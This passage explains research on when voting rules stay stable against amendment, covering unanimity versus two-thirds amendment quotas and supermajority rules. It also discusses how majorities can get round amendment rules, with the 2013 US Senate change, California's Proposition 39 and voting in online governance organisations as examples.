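
So far the group has used one rule for everything. Barbera and Jackson also study constitutions with two quotas, s for ordinary decisions and S for changing s. Such a constitution is stable if no other ordinary quota has the support of S voters. They prove that a constitution requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing s is stable in every society their model allows.

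Simple majority is robust if only a unanimous vote can change it. As explained earlier, no rival gives voters a better average chance of getting their way, so no rival can benefit everyone. This argument holds for any belief and any rival. Gafni extends it to all neutral weighted rules by multiplying each voter's chance by their weight before adding. A wide range of rules that share power are therefore robust under the same condition.

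By the theorem about linear inequalities used for inverted ballots, an ordinary rule is robust under unanimous amendment if and only if the voters can be given weights, none negative and not all zero, such that the lighter group never wins. The exactly-two rule rejects proposals that everyone supports, so if the voters expect only such proposals, they all vote to replace it. They would also all vote to replace the rule "voter 1 for and voter 2 against", although that rule survives under every belief when it decides on its own replacement. A robust rule can violate monotonicity only in how it breaks ties in weight or treats voters with no weight. For example, if voters 1 and 2 have equal weight and voter 3 has none, voter 3's inverted ballot could settle disagreements between the other two.

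Supermajority rules do not become robust even under these weaker demands. Suppose five voters need four votes to pass a proposal and expect each proposal to have three supporters, drawn at random. Each voter gets their way 40% of the time but would get it 60% of the time under simple majority. All five therefore prefer to switch, and even requiring unanimity to change the rule would not prevent it.

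Simple majority can also be replaced when amendments require less than unanimity. Barbera and Jackson describe a society of 16 voters, of whom 11 support almost every change and five support almost none. When a proposal has exactly six supporters, they almost certainly all come from the 11, so each of the 11 has a 6/11 chance of being among them. With five supporters, the chance is only 5/11. The 11 therefore want a quota of six. If amendments need two thirds of the votes, or 11 out of 16, the 11 can replace simple majority with that quota. A two-thirds requirement is enough to protect simple majority when at least a third of the voters would oppose raising the quota and at least a third would oppose lowering it.

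These voters do not yet know what they will want. Jeong and Kim (2023), in *Stable constitutions*, consider voters who already know their own preferences when they vote on the rule. They find that, among constitutions made up of anonymous rules, the same ones are stable whether or not voters also know one another's preferences.

*Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025), also by Hermida-Rivera, studies voters who care only about power. A minimal winning coalition will replace a rule if at least one of its members gains and none loses. Under these assumptions, every stable rule must give somebody a veto, and every rule that requires the agreement of all members of a fixed group is stable. Unanimity is therefore stable, although voters who care about outcomes might all want to abandon it. Gafni's remark that only dictatorships are stable among weighted rules does not fit this theorem, since unanimity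 is a weighted rule. A trio is unstable because two members can drop the third and divide the power between themselves.

Under the same assumptions, simple majority with unanimous amendment is stable, but simple majority with two-thirds amendment is not, because no single legislator can then veto an amendment. The paper credits political parties with keeping such constitutions in place, since a disciplined party with more than a third of the seats can block a two-thirds amendment.

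### Getting round the amendment rule

Gafni is wary of two-level constitutions because the ordinary rule controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers. An ordinary majority may be able to use these to turn the amendment rule into a "dead letter". If three voters out of five can deprive the other two of influence through ordinary motions, they do not need an amendment to do so.

This can happen even when nobody takes over budgets or offices. The US Senate formally needs 67 votes to change its rules, but in 2013 a simple majority reinterpreted one of them, ending the 60-vote requirement for most nominations. California's rules required two thirds of the votes for school bond and tax measures but let voters change that requirement by a simple majority. Barbera and Jackson report that Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% in 2000 with 53.4% of the vote.

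The amendment rule must also be secure against changes to itself. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* points out that most constitutions allow the amendment procedure to amend itself, so a coalition too small to change the ordinary rule might first lower the bar for amendments. Under unanimity, one objector can block that step too.

Online organisations could write the separation into their software, which would apply the rules without reinterpreting them. Gafni notes a similar arrangement in one such organisation, the Optimism Collective, where a second chamber votes on changes to governance. But protecting the voting rule in software does not stop votes from changing hands. Gafni cites Kitzler and colleagues, who found that the balance of voting power shifted shortly before the decision on more than 14% of motions in such organisations.

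The objection seems to limit the result without refuting it. Requiring unanimity to amend the voting rule protects simple majority from being openly replaced, which is the only threat in the model. To stop a majority from taking power by other means, the group would also have to require unanimity on subjects such as the budget, appointments and the right to vote. Each addition would let every member veto more of the group's ordinary business, and voters who expect to be blocked more often than outvoted would want to remove that veto.
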